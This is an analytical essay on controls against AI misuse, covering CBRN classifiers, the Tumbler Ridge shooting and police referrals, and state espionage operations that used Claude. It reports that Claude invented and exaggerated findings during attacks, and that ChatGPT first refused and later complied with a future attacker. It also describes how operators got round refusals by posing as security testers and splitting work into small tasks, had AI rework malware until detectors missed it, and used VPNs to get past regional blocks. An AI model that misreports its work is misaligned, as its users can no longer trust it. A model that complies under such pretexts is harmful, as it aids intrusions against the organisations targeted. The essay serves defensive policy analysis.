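Without waiting for better trials, Anthropic added classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. According to Zhang and colleagues, one reason was that Anthropic's own trials had shown notable uplift for novices in acquiring biological weapons. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* reports measured uplift of 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4, a smaller model.

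Anthropic designed the classifiers to block extended help with the whole process of making a weapon, when that help goes beyond what an attacker could manage without AI. Such help is most useful to someone with a basic scientific education but no specialist to consult. The block applies to everyone using the general version of the model, whatever reason they give. It is less effective against professional researchers, who need less help and can ask narrower questions.

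A strict, uniform rule makes more sense here than for fraud. Very few people have an honest need for detailed help with making a weapon, and one successful attack could kill an enormous number of people. A filter can therefore be worth having even if it stops many more honest requests than dangerous ones. This reasoning does not apply to every ideologue. A politically motivated hacker, for example, does far less damage and asks questions that many honest programmers also ask.

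Checking users' credentials would not reliably have stopped Aum. Endo had done postgraduate research at a leading university, and the group ran a hospital, which gave it a respectable reason to buy biological supplies. A classifier applied to the content of a request would give the same result whatever the user's credentials.

The threat of punishment did not deter Aum's leaders either. After members murdered a lawyer representing followers' families, along with his wife and baby son, Asahara gathered the killers and had an aide read them the relevant law, which set death as the penalty. One of the killers later fled with $1.5 million, but Danzig and colleagues found no sign that the risk of punishment weakened the group's commitment to its weapons. Police attention did disrupt the work. Aum stopped spraying and dismantled its equipment after neighbours complained of a smell and officers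 came to ask about it. The group responded much more to obstacles than to penalties, which favours deterrence by denial.

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic reported that an early version of their classifiers cut the success rate of attempts to get round the model's safeguards from 86 to 4.4 per cent. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by only 0.38 percentage points, but running the model took about 24 per cent more computing power.

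A classifier's average error rate across all customers can hide a much higher rate for biologists, who ask most of the questions that a biology classifier might mistake for dangerous ones. Wybitul estimated that about 0.85 per cent of queries concern pathogens. If a classifier wrongly blocked 0.38 per cent of all requests, and all of those requests were about pathogens, it would block nearly half of the pathogen questions. The real share is probably much lower, but a virologist could still find a model almost unusable while the company reports a negligible error rate. A developer could measure the effect on biologists directly by having working biologists record which of their ordinary questions the classifier blocks.

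Some of these researchers develop vaccines and tests, so blocking them also weakens society's defences. Blocked researchers may switch to a less capable model or spend time rewording harmless questions. A company can reduce these problems by giving approved laboratories a less restricted version of its model.

### Should physical controls come first?

Some critics would rather restrict access to materials than to information. *Thoughts on Governing Catastrophic AI Misuse Risk* (Ben_N, 2026), a post by a self-described outsider to the field, proposes starting with physical chokepoints, and its main example is mandatory screening of DNA orders. Many biologists buy DNA from companies that make it to order and can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is.

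Ben_N would keep classifiers and refusals but use broad limits on access to models only as a last resort. Such limits concentrate power in a few companies and governments, and leave everyone else with less time to understand and adapt to new models. Ben_N would instead give defenders the most capable models before the public.

Aum's history gives this view some support. The group avoided legitimate suppliers of bacteria because it feared that an order could be traced. Its biological programme failed, and Bleek thinks the group most likely never obtained a strain capable of causing harm. Its chemists could buy materials freely because the Chemical Weapons Convention did not take effect until 1997, and the weapons they made killed people. Differences in skill also contributed, so the comparison does not show how much of the biological programme's failure was due to supply.

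Physical controls also have weaknesses. A group that runs a hospital or a genuine laboratory may pass a customer check. AI can also help people evade DNA screening. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for AI agents, every agent tested beat the median human expert on a task about doing this.

That result is a good reason to use both controls. Suppose, as an invented example, that screening stops 80 per cent of dangerous orders when the buyer has no AI help, but only 40 per cent when the buyer has it. A classifier that blocks advice on evasion would then preserve half of the screening's value. But it would not affect attackers who use a capable downloaded model, so stopping them would require better screening.

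Ben_N's strongest argument is for building screening first, because it covers users whom no AI company can see and does not prevent biologists from asking questions. But this does not justify minimal limits on models, because any single barrier may fail and a pathogen that spreads cannot be recalled. Ben_N accepts that stricter limits may be necessary for open-weight models, or if making a weapon ever becomes cheap, fast and hard to detect.

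### How much rarity matters

Very few groups have tried to kill on a large scale with biological agents. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, could name only Aum. Bleek counts two known efforts outside governments to make and spread anthrax or airborne biological weapons: Aum's, and the anthrax letters sent to American politicians and journalists in 2001. The FBI attributed the letters, which killed five people, to a scientist at a US Army laboratory.

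A rare event can still justify precautions if it is harmful enough. Suppose, as an invented example, that one group makes a serious attempt every 20 years, that AI raises its chance of success from 1 to 3 per cent, and that a success would kill a million people. The AI then adds

(1 ÷ 20) × 0.02 × 1,000,000 = 1,000

expected deaths a year, even though most decades would pass without an attack. A classifier that prevented half of that increase would save an average of 500 lives a year. All of these inputs are guesses, and the answer changes in proportion to each of them.

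The number of past attempts may also be a poor guide to the future. Some groups probably never tried because they expected to fail. After his attempts failed, Asahara came to suspect that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. If AI makes success look more likely, more groups may try.

Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* judged that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future version of Active Site's trial found that AI gave a fivefold uplift in laboratory work. It is plausible that the risk would rise by less than the uplift, because an attacker also needs the intent, the materials and a way to avoid discovery.

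The rarity of attackers matters more when a company decides what to do after a classifier has blocked a request. Suppose 10 of a model's 100 million users are planning a biological attack, and a classifier flags 9 of them along with 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag about 100,000 innocent people, or roughly 11,000 for every attacker it flags. Withholding one answer from each of them may be acceptable, but banning them all would be much harder to justify, and reporting them all to the police would overwhelm investigators with false leads. Before banning or reporting anyone, a company needs evidence beyond the blocked request, such as a stated wish to kill or repeated attempts to get round the block.

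## A lone attacker: the Tumbler Ridge shooting and police referrals

An AI company that waits for proof before reporting a user to the police will usually wait too long. In June 2025, OpenAI banned the account of a ChatGPT user in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, for breaking its rules on violence, but did not tell the police. Eight months later, the user killed eight people.

### A ban without a report

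OpenAI's automated system flagged the account, and staff reviewed it to decide whether to ban the user and whether to tell the police. O’Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, later explained that the reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning", which the company required at the time before a referral. Some of the safety staff reportedly disagreed and wanted to tell the police (Vennavally-Rao, 2026).

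The user opened a second account. OpenAI's system for catching banned users who return missed it, and the company found the account only after the attacker's name became public. Outsiders still do not know whether anything on the second account was flagged. ChatGPT initially refused some of the user's requests but later complied.

On 10 February 2026, the 18-year-old attacker killed two family members at home, then five children and an educational assistant at the local secondary school. Another 25 people were wounded, and the attacker died by suicide.

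The attacker may have had a confidant. In October, American prosecutors charged a 30-year-old from Washington State with conspiracy. According to ABC News' *Washington resident conspired with Canadian school shooter before attack, officials say* (2026), the two had allegedly been in contact for six months. The confidant allegedly gave advice on firearms and on hiding the plot, tried at times to talk the attacker out of it, and never contacted the police. Within days of the shooting, Canada's national police force, the RCMP, contacted the American authorities after receiving information from one of the online platforms the attacker had used, which the RCMP (2026) does not name.

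Nobody can know whether a report in June 2025 would have prevented the attack. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said that OpenAI had the opportunity to prevent it. According to the Associated Press, the attacker already had a history of police visits. Another visit might have changed nothing, or it might have given officers grounds to seize any guns they found. The strongest criticism of OpenAI is that, by not reporting the account, it denied police the chance to compare it with what they already knew and possibly intervene.

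### What OpenAI changed

On 26 February, O'Leary wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, with a list of changes. "Several months" earlier, OpenAI had worked with experts in mental health, behaviour and policing to loosen its criteria for referring accounts to police. The new criteria can cover a user who poses an imminent risk but has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary said that OpenAI would refer the banned account under these criteria if it discovered the account now. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and periodic checks on how sensitive its automated alarms are.

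The dates suggest that OpenAI missed a second chance to refer the attacker to police. If it loosened the criteria several months before the letter, the new criteria were probably in use before the shooting, and applying them to accounts it had already banned for violence could have led to a referral in time. Rechecking banned accounts whenever the criteria change takes fairly little work, because a company has far fewer banned accounts than users.

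In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. Eby called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", as Turki (2026) reports in *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*. A few days later the company described its procedure in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Automated tools look for warning signs in what users write and how they behave. Trained staff read the flagged conversations in context and can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for deeper investigation. OpenAI tells the police when it finds an "imminent and credible" risk to others. This standard is worded much as it was in 2025, but the company now accepts less explicit evidence that a case meets it.

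On 30 October, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company gave no baseline, so outsiders cannot tell whether referrals have risen since the shooting. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so OpenAI referred at most about one in a million of them that quarter.

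In the same announcement, OpenAI said ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks and will be able to end a chat when a user seems fixated on violence. If that happens repeatedly, OpenAI may pause the account. Under-18s will also lose access to practical information about weapons (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). OpenAI plans to publish its first safety report on these matters in early 2027.

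On 3 December, 21 prosecutors from across the United States wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other AI companies, asking them to do more. According to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026), they asked for human review of high-risk conversations about firearms and for referral of serious threats to the police or to mental health crisis teams. They also want a chatbot to enter a "crisis protocol" when a user shows both an interest in guns and violent or suicidal intent, and to stay in it even if the user then calls the conversation role play. They complained that OpenAI has no policy requiring it to alert the police when a user indicates a plan to harm others.

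### Why monitoring suits this attacker

A gunman needs far less technical help than someone trying to make a biological weapon. In 2018, James Silver, Andre Simons and Sarah Craun published an FBI study of 63 people who had carried out or attempted public shootings in the United States between 2000 and 2013. About 40 per cent had legally bought a gun for the attack, and another 35 per cent already had one. A model that refuses to discuss guns does little to hinder such a person, and in the Tumbler Ridge case a human was allegedly giving advice on firearms anyway.

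The prosecutors argue that chatbots tend to mirror their users and so can validate a wish to hurt people. If they are right, a model can strengthen an attacker's intent without adding to their capability, and refusing to join in a violent fantasy does some good even when the facts are available elsewhere. The prosecutors relied on individual cases, which cannot show how often this happens.

The other controls suit this kind of attacker even less. Verified access restricts unusual capabilities, but this attacker used an ordinary chatbot. The threat of punishment does little to deter someone who expects to die, although it might persuade a confidant to call the police. Bans can ruin a fraudster who needs thousands of cheap conversations, but a person planning one attack needs only one replacement account. A ban without a police referral can even make matters worse, because the company can no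 longer monitor a person it had identified as dangerous.

What makes monitoring promising is leakage, which researchers have measured in several groups of attackers:

- **School attackers.** The US Secret Service and Department of Education studied 37 attacks on American schools between 1974 and 2000. In 81 per cent of them, at least one other person knew that the attacker was considering or planning something. That person was usually a friend, schoolmate or sibling.
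- **Active shooters.** In the FBI study, 56 per cent leaked their intent to someone other than the target. Seven of the eight shooters under 18 did so, compared with 28 of the 55 adults.
- **Mass public shooters.** Jillian Peterson and colleagues examined 170 people who had carried out mass public shootings in the United States between 1966 and 2019. They found leakage in 47 per cent of cases, more often among those who had been suicidal or had received counselling.
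- **Lone terrorists.** Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert studied 119 lone-actor terrorists in 2014 and found that family or friends knew of the intent in 64 per cent of cases.

People who hear a threat often keep it to themselves. In the FBI study, someone reported the shooter's worrying behaviour to the police in only 41 per cent of cases. A friend may not believe the threat, or may not want to get the person into trouble. A company has less reason to protect a user, and it can reread the user's exact words instead of relying on memory.

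These figures do not show how often attackers confide in a chatbot. The researchers counted disclosures to people, mostly before chatbots were in wide use, and attackers may tell a chatbot more or less than they would tell a friend. The studies also started with known attackers, so they can estimate what share of attackers talk about violence first, but not what share of people who talk about violence go on to attack. A company deciding whether to call the police needs the second figure, which is much lower.

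### A hundred planners among a billion users

Suppose a billion people use a chatbot and 100 of them are planning an attack. A detector that catches 99 per cent of the planners and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the other users would produce 99 true alarms and about 100,000 false ones. Even with a detector this accurate, only about one flagged user in 1,000 would be dangerous, because planners are so rare.

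In terms of odds, the calculation is

odds after a test = odds before it × (share of planners who test positive ÷ share of others who test positive)

Before the test, the odds that a given user is a planner are 1 to 10 million. A positive result multiplies those odds by 0.99 ÷ 0.0001 = 9,900, which raises them to only about 1 to 1,010.

More tests can improve them further. Suppose human reviewers read every flagged conversation, keep 90 per cent of the real planners and dismiss 99 per cent of the other users. Suppose the company then looks for a second signal, such as a return under a new account after a ban for violence, and finds one for 60 per cent of the remaining planners and 2 per cent of the remaining innocent users.

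| Stage | Planners left | Innocent users left | Share who are planners |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 1 billion | 0.00001% |
| After the detector | 99 | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| After human review | 89 | 1,000 | 8% |
| After a second signal | 53 | 20 | 73% |

Human review is feasible at this scale. At 15 minutes per case, 100,000 cases take 25,000 hours, or about 14 full-time reviewers for a year. Missed attackers are the more serious problem, because the two extra tests exclude 46 of the 99 planners the detector had found.

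The calculation is optimistic in two ways. It assumes that nearly every planner writes something revealing. If only half do, the detector finds about 50, and about 27 remain after the later stages. It also assumes that reviewers can correct the detector's mistakes. A classifier and a tired reviewer may both flag a novelist's realistic murder plot, because both are judging the same text. If reviewers dismiss only 90 per cent of the innocent users instead of 99 per cent, 10,000 innocent users remain after review and 200 after the second signal. Planners then make up only about a fifth of the users left.

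A second signal therefore helps most when it comes from outside the conversation, such as a relative's complaint, an earlier threat at school or a recent gun purchase. An AI company rarely knows of these, but the police are more likely to. In Canada, where gun owners need a licence, an officer can check without a visit whether a person has one and whether anyone has called the police about them before. If police forces agree to make these checks first, a company can refer more cases without causing more needless visits.

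### Where to set the threshold

How sure a company should be before it calls the police depends on how much good a correct referral does and how much harm a mistaken one does.

Suppose that reporting a real planner stops the attack one time in four, and that a society would accept 400 needless police visits to stop one attack. It should then accept up to 100 needless visits for each planner reported. Reporting all of the detector's raw alarms would exceed that limit, with more than 1,000 innocent people for every planner, while reporting only the reviewed cases would stay well below it, with about 11.

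Requiring the second signal would spare another 980 innocent people a visit but leave 36 planners unreported. That is about 27 visits avoided for each planner missed, well under the limit of 100. On these assumptions, the company should report after human review without waiting for the second signal. If needless visits were ten times as harmful, the limit would fall to 10 per planner. The reviewed cases would then slightly exceed the limit, and the company should wait for the second signal.

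This suggests that OpenAI's threshold in 2025 was probably too high. Requiring credible and imminent planning means requiring strong evidence in every case, but a company could be wrong about most of the people it reports and still do more good than harm. The imminence requirement is a particular problem because attackers may prepare for months, and the police have more options early on. The looser criteria are an improvement, but without OpenAI's error rates, nobody outside the company can tell whether they are still too strict or now too loose.

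The company's first safety report could settle some of this. The number of referrals doesn't show how accurate they were. It would be more useful to know how many led police to a weapon or a plan, how many police closed as harmless, and how many they never followed up. OpenAI could also check for attackers it missed. Mass attackers are usually named, so after each attack the company can find out whether the person had an account, whether its systems flagged it, and what the reviewers decided. Publishing these totals would do almost nothing to help attackers avoid detection.

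A company can also alert people other than the police. OpenAI notifies parents in some cases when a teenager with a linked account shows signs of acute distress, and since July it has also told them when it deactivates such an account over violence. In April it said that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact. A call from a parent or a crisis worker does less harm than an unnecessary police visit, so a company can justify it on weaker evidence. It may also suit many of these people better, since Peterson and colleagues found a link between leakage and suicidal feelings. But a parent may not know what to do, and in some homes a parent may be the intended victim.

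### What the law requires

OpenAI's referrals are largely voluntary. American law allows online providers to give the authorities a user's messages in an emergency that threatens someone's life, but does not generally require them to. It does require them to report any child sexual abuse material they find, although they do not have to look for it. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires hosting services to inform the authorities when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life. It is less clear that this rule covers a private conversation with a chatbot.

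Courts may create a duty before legislatures do. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026 (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The province wants the company to pay public costs such as policing, health care and a replacement school. The suit is the 38th Tumbler Ridge case against OpenAI in the same Californian federal court, according to *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026). The province alleges that OpenAI's reviewers recommended telling the police and that its leaders declined. As of late September, OpenAI had not responded to the substance of any of these claims, and no court had tested them.

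The province's first claim relies on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 California Supreme Court decision. A student had told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, and two months later he killed her. The court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person.

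Extending this duty to an AI company would be a large step. A therapist has a professional relationship with each patient and is trained to judge how dangerous they are. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, and its employees will never read about most of them. California has also narrowed the therapist's duty by statute to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim, and a user may talk about violence without naming anyone. But the claim is easier to defend when staff have read and banned the account. A court could impose a duty in such cases without making companies responsible for every conversation.

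*Tarasoff* is also a warning about how little a report may achieve. The police did hear about that threat, and the woman still died.

Bill C-34, which Canada's government introduced in June 2026, would require a chatbot to interrupt a user who expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and direct them to a crisis service where a person is immediately available. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) calls this requirement almost certainly a response to Tumbler Ridge. The bill would not require companies to report such users to the police. They would have to publish any procedure they have for alerting the police and how often they use it, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault. A new regulator could issue guidance on when to contact the police, as the legal network GALA notes. If the bill had been in force in 2025, OpenAI could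 have kept its high threshold for police referrals, but the public would have known more about it.

The Canadian Press' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking* (2026) reports that Parliament had still not passed the bill on 19 November and that experts were urging members to do so. British Columbia's attorney general has separately asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

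A strict duty to report would lead companies to report too many people if they could be fined for missing an attacker but lost nothing by reporting an innocent person. In the invented example, the company would be tempted to send the police all 1,089 reviewed cases, or even the raw alarms. An article in The Epoch Times makes a similar objection to the Canadian bill, which threatens penalties of up to 3 per cent of global revenue for obligations that the article describes as unclear. Limiting the duty to cases that a trained person has judged dangerous would reduce over-reporting, but it might discourage companies from reviewing cases.

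### Privacy, police visits and unmonitored tools

People tell chatbots things they would not tell a doctor or a spouse. In the invented example, reviewers read the private conversations of 100,000 innocent users to find 89 planners. Dominican Republic Post's *The chatbot murder guide* (2026), a republished Al Jazeera article, quotes the civil liberties lawyer Jenin Younes, who thinks forcing companies to set up surveillance is "probably a bridge too far". Younes also accepts that AI might help people commit mass killings and finds this concern hard to dismiss.

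OpenAI says that automated tools do the first search and that its reviewers have limited access under confidentiality rules. These protections reduce the intrusion, but users have to trust the company to follow them. The objection is also stronger against a government that orders companies to search than against a company that checks its own service. *Bill C-34* apparently does not require services to search proactively for harmful content, according to Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance*.

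Monitoring could also backfire if people who might have talked through their violent thoughts stay silent because they have heard that companies call the police. There is some evidence for this from therapy. Griffin Edwards compared American states that adopted *Tarasoff*-style laws at different times and estimated in 2014 that a mandatory duty to warn raised homicides by about 5 per cent. This may be because patients stopped confiding in therapists, or because therapists avoided dangerous patients. This is a single study of state-level data, and a chatbot is a poor substitute for a therapist, but the finding is still a good reason to reserve police referrals for serious cases and offer help in the rest.

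A needless police visit can embarrass someone or get them killed. In Wichita, Kansas, in 2017, a hoax call led armed officers to expect a killer, and they shot an unarmed man dead at his own door. A malicious person could try to cause a similar visit by typing threats into someone else's account.

Mistakes are also hard to avoid. In August 2026, Anthropic reported a user to the San Francisco police over apparent threats against its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The user had claimed to own a rifle, but later told a newspaper that it was a joke. The police neither detained nor charged the user. This may have been a false alarm, but few people would want a company to ignore such a message. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, told Al Jazeera that current models cannot reliably tell whether a conversation is hypothetical or likely to lead to harm. This is a stronger argument against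 letting a model contact the police by itself than against referrals by trained people, provided that the police know how uncertain the information is and respond proportionately.

The last objection is that dangerous users will move to tools that nobody monitors, such as downloaded open-weight models. Some surely will, and publicity about referrals may encourage them, but the Tumbler Ridge case suggests that others will not bother. After OpenAI banned the attacker for breaking its rules on violence, the attacker knew that the company was watching but still opened another account there. Most customers of the DDoS-for-hire sites were similarly careless about hiding their identities.

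One case cannot show how common this is, and the alleged confidant's advice on secrecy shows that attackers can learn to hide. But monitoring does not have to catch everyone. A person who moves to a private model may still reveal their intent to a friend, a relative or an online forum, so schools and police forces need a way to receive those warnings. If an attacker stays on a monitored service, the company should use the chance to detect them, as long as somebody is ready to act on what the reviewers find.

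## State espionage: three operations that used Claude

Unlike a lone attacker, someone who spies for a foreign government is rarely within reach of the police. An AI company that finds a spy among its customers has to decide whether to close the account, warn the people under attack, or keep watching to learn more. Anthropic has described three spying operations that used Claude, which it calls GTG-1002, GTG-20006 and GTG-10007.

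| Operation | Who Anthropic thinks ran it | Organisations targeted | Known results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | A Chinese state-sponsored group | About 30 | A handful of break-ins |
| GTG-20006 | Operators whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage | More than 20 | Email from at least eight organisations; over 300,000 national identity records |
| GTG-10007 | Chinese speakers, including two undergraduates | About 50 | Student data, citizens' records, access to a retailer's systems |

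### GTG-1002: an attack run mostly by AI

Anthropic detected GTG-1002's sustained attack in mid-September 2025. The targets included technology and chemical companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The group had built software that split each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to several copies of Claude. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Humans chose the targets and approved the main decisions, such as which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a human spent two to ten minutes checking the results.

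Refusals did not prevent this, because the operators told Claude that they worked for security firms testing their clients' defences, which is a common job, and each small task looked ordinary on its own. Google has also seen attackers pose as students and researchers to avoid refusals. Claude's mistakes probably slowed the group more than its refusals did. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check everything.

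The SecureWorld news article *Anthropic* (2025) quotes the company as attributing the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group with "high confidence". Anthropic did not publish its evidence. It also left out technical clues, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that would have let others look for the same group. Security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, criticised the omission at the time. The choice of targets and the campaign's professional organisation fit a state, but outsiders have to take the attribution largely on trust.

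Over ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them and informed the authorities and affected organisations. The bans could not undo the break-ins, and Anthropic found signs that the group had already passed its access to victims' networks on to other teams for longer-term spying. In those networks, warning the victim mattered more than banning the account, because only the victim could lock the intruders out.

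### GTG-20006: spying on Ukraine and its suppliers

GTG-20006 mainly targeted Ukraine's government, its armed forces, and companies that make parts for military drones. One operator was a Russian speaker who used the name JackPoterz. Anthropic says its attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the actor to Midnight Blizzard. That is Microsoft's name for a group that the American and British governments identify as part of Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. This is a weaker claim than saying that the SVR employed these operators.

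The group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and spent several days studying stolen drone software. It broke into at least three suppliers of hotel Wi-Fi to reach guests with links to Ukraine. It also took records from a technology authority in North Africa, so its interests went beyond the war. Microsoft described the hotel attacks in July 2026, which gives part of Anthropic's account some outside support.

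The operators used AI at every stage, from researching targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. AI agents also checked whether security products detected the group's malware, and altered the malware until it went undetected. Defenders have long relied on detection to slow spies down, because a group has to build new tools once everyone can detect its old ones. If a model can rebuild the tools automatically, defenders lose much of that advantage.

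Anthropic says it disrupted the operation, but does not say how it found the operation or whether the operators returned. A ban could not take away their malware, servers or stolen passwords, but it could interrupt the automatic rebuilding until they connected another model. Anthropic published technical clues this time, and defenders would have had their best chance of catching the group if they used those clues during the interruption.

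### GTG-10007: spies, contractors or students?

The third group probably worked from Changsha, a city in southern China. Two of its members were computing undergraduates at a university in the same province. One had interned at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, QiAnXin.

Claude ran much of the group's work, some of it while the operators were away. AI agents mapped the networks of foreign governments, looked for flaws in security products and collected public documents about the US military. In one month, a project on network equipment produced more than a dozen possible *zero-days*, flaws that a product's maker does not yet know about. Anthropic calls this a sustained espionage operation but does not name a government sponsor, and most of the clues have more than one reasonable explanation.

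| Clue | If the group worked for the state | If it did not |
|---|---|---|
| It probed government networks in the Middle East, Europe and Southeast Asia | An agency had asked for access | The members hoped to sell access or impress an employer |
| It turned US military documents into intelligence-style digests for a portal | Officials were reading them | The portal was a sample of what the group could offer |
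| One student was applying for an offensive hacking job | The student already did such work and wanted a permanent post | The operation was practice for the job |
| The operators did their hands-on hacking only against victims in China | Domestic security agencies wanted the data | Chinese targets were familiar and convenient to practise on |

The line between state and private work is also unclear in China. In March 2025, American prosecutors charged employees of i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor. They alleged that the company sometimes hacked on government orders and sometimes on its own initiative, then tried to sell the stolen data to state security agencies. If GTG-10007 worked like that, nobody could have known at the time of a theft whether it was state espionage, because that depended on whether an agency later bought the data.

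The published evidence fits contractors or ambitious students at least as well as an official operation. This uncertainty makes little difference to a ban, because Anthropic can justify one by what the accounts did. It matters more for punishment, because a student has more reason to fear it than a serving officer does.

Anthropic banned the accounts it linked to the group and added monitoring to catch related activity. The operators still knew about the flaws they had found. The best way to stop them from using those flaws is to tell the makers of the affected products, who can then fix them. Anthropic says it shared intelligence with industry partners where appropriate, but does not say whether it told these makers.

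### What refusals, bans and regional blocks take from a state

A state with its own programmers gains mostly in scale from AI. If a model does a share *a* of the work, and the number of staff is what limits an operation, the same staff can handle

1 ÷ (1 − *a*)

times as much work. For GTG-1002, where Claude did 80 to 90 per cent, that would be five to ten times as much. The real gain was probably smaller, because the operators had to check Claude's invented findings.

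Suppose a ban forces a group to switch from a model that does 85 per cent of its work to one that does 70 per cent. Its capacity falls from about 6.7 times what it could do without AI to about 3.3 times. Halving the number of attacks is well worth doing, but the group can still do far more than it could before it had AI. The reduction lasts only until a better alternative appears.

Russian influence campaigns have shown the same persistence. In 2024, OpenAI exposed a covert campaign it called Stop News, probably run by a marketing company. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) reports that the operators were back a year later and were also trying to make videos with other companies' tools.

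Refusals can still remove the worst parts of an operation. Anthropic banned a Russian-speaking user in the Central African Republic who was producing pro-Russian material for a local radio station. The user had wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the user attributed the story to anonymous sources instead. The propaganda continued, but the refusal may have protected those people.

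Regional blocks achieve less. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, yet staff of three Iranian state propaganda bodies used Claude through virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location, and registered with foreign phone numbers. Users can also get around the blocks through resellers. A state user can even reach Claude unintentionally. According to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, the Chinese AI companies Moonshot and DeepSeek silently forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and passed off its answers as their own. One of those customers, who Anthropic thinks probably belonged to the Chinese military, submitted footage of a person under surveillance. Anthropic can ban the forwarding company's accounts, but the customer may notice only a change in the quality of the answers.

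Users who get around a regional block still leave clues. Many honest people use a VPN, but a user who also registers with a foreign phone number and writes about work for an Iranian ministry is easier to pick out.

### Do other companies see the same pattern?

Google's evidence comes from a wider range of sources than Anthropic's. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) drew on the use of Google's own model, Gemini, and on break-ins investigated by its subsidiary Mandiant. Investigators who start from the victim's computers can find attackers who never used a Google product.

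In November, Google described the first attack that AI had run entirely without human involvement, according to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026). The attackers' system compared software before and after security updates, worked out what the updates had repaired, and attacked computers that had not installed them. The targets included French media, entertainment and education websites. The system combined leading commercial models with models on the attackers' own machines, so no AI company could have monitored or switched off all of it.

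Google attributed the attack only to Russian speakers because the main clue was Russian-language comments in the code. The comments suggest where the programmers come from but, much as with GTG-10007, not whether they work for a government, a gang or themselves. Google also found a group linked to China that was building an automated attack system, probably for espionage. These findings support Anthropic's account of growing automation and suggest that bans will affect a smaller share of future attacks.

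OpenAI's evidence comes mostly from influence campaigns, which try to shape public opinion while hiding who is behind them. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes two that the company exposed in October. Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local employees apparently did not know who they were working for. The operators used VPNs because OpenAI does not allow access from Russia. An Iranian campaign placed nearly 100 articles under the names of seven invented journalists. OpenAI thought a commercial firm might have run this campaign for a client, so here too it could not tell a state operation from hired work.

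The Russian operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to a superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The reports gave OpenAI a list of what the operators said they had done. They also shed light on campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia, as Huo notes in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). In one campaign, the operators said they had emailed schools in Lima under the name of the local education authority, telling them to hold events honouring Ukraine that mentioned a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. Newspapers in Peru and Poland carried matching stories. But the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so OpenAI had to check each claim.

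Chinese users made similar mistakes. ChatGPT refused to help a person linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The same person asked it to edit status reports that revealed a much larger effort to suppress dissent. Monitoring was more useful than the refusal in this case, since OpenAI says the operator used more than one AI model.

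OpenAI and Anthropic may also have seen parts of the same organisation. OpenAI found signs that its Latin American case was connected to Politology, reportedly a successor to the influence work of the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company. Anthropic also linked its user in the Central African Republic to Politology, and says the SVR reportedly took control of the organisation in late 2023. Neither company could have seen both operations from its own records, so they have good reason to share what they find.

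### How far to trust the companies' accounts

These companies find operators who give themselves away, as the Iranian propagandists did when they hid their location but named their employers in conversation. A more disciplined service might look like an ordinary software firm in the logs, or use only its own models. The published cases therefore make monitoring look more effective against states than it is. Even a careless operator can get past a company's own checks. Anthropic discovered the user in the Central African Republic only after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Wagner Group.

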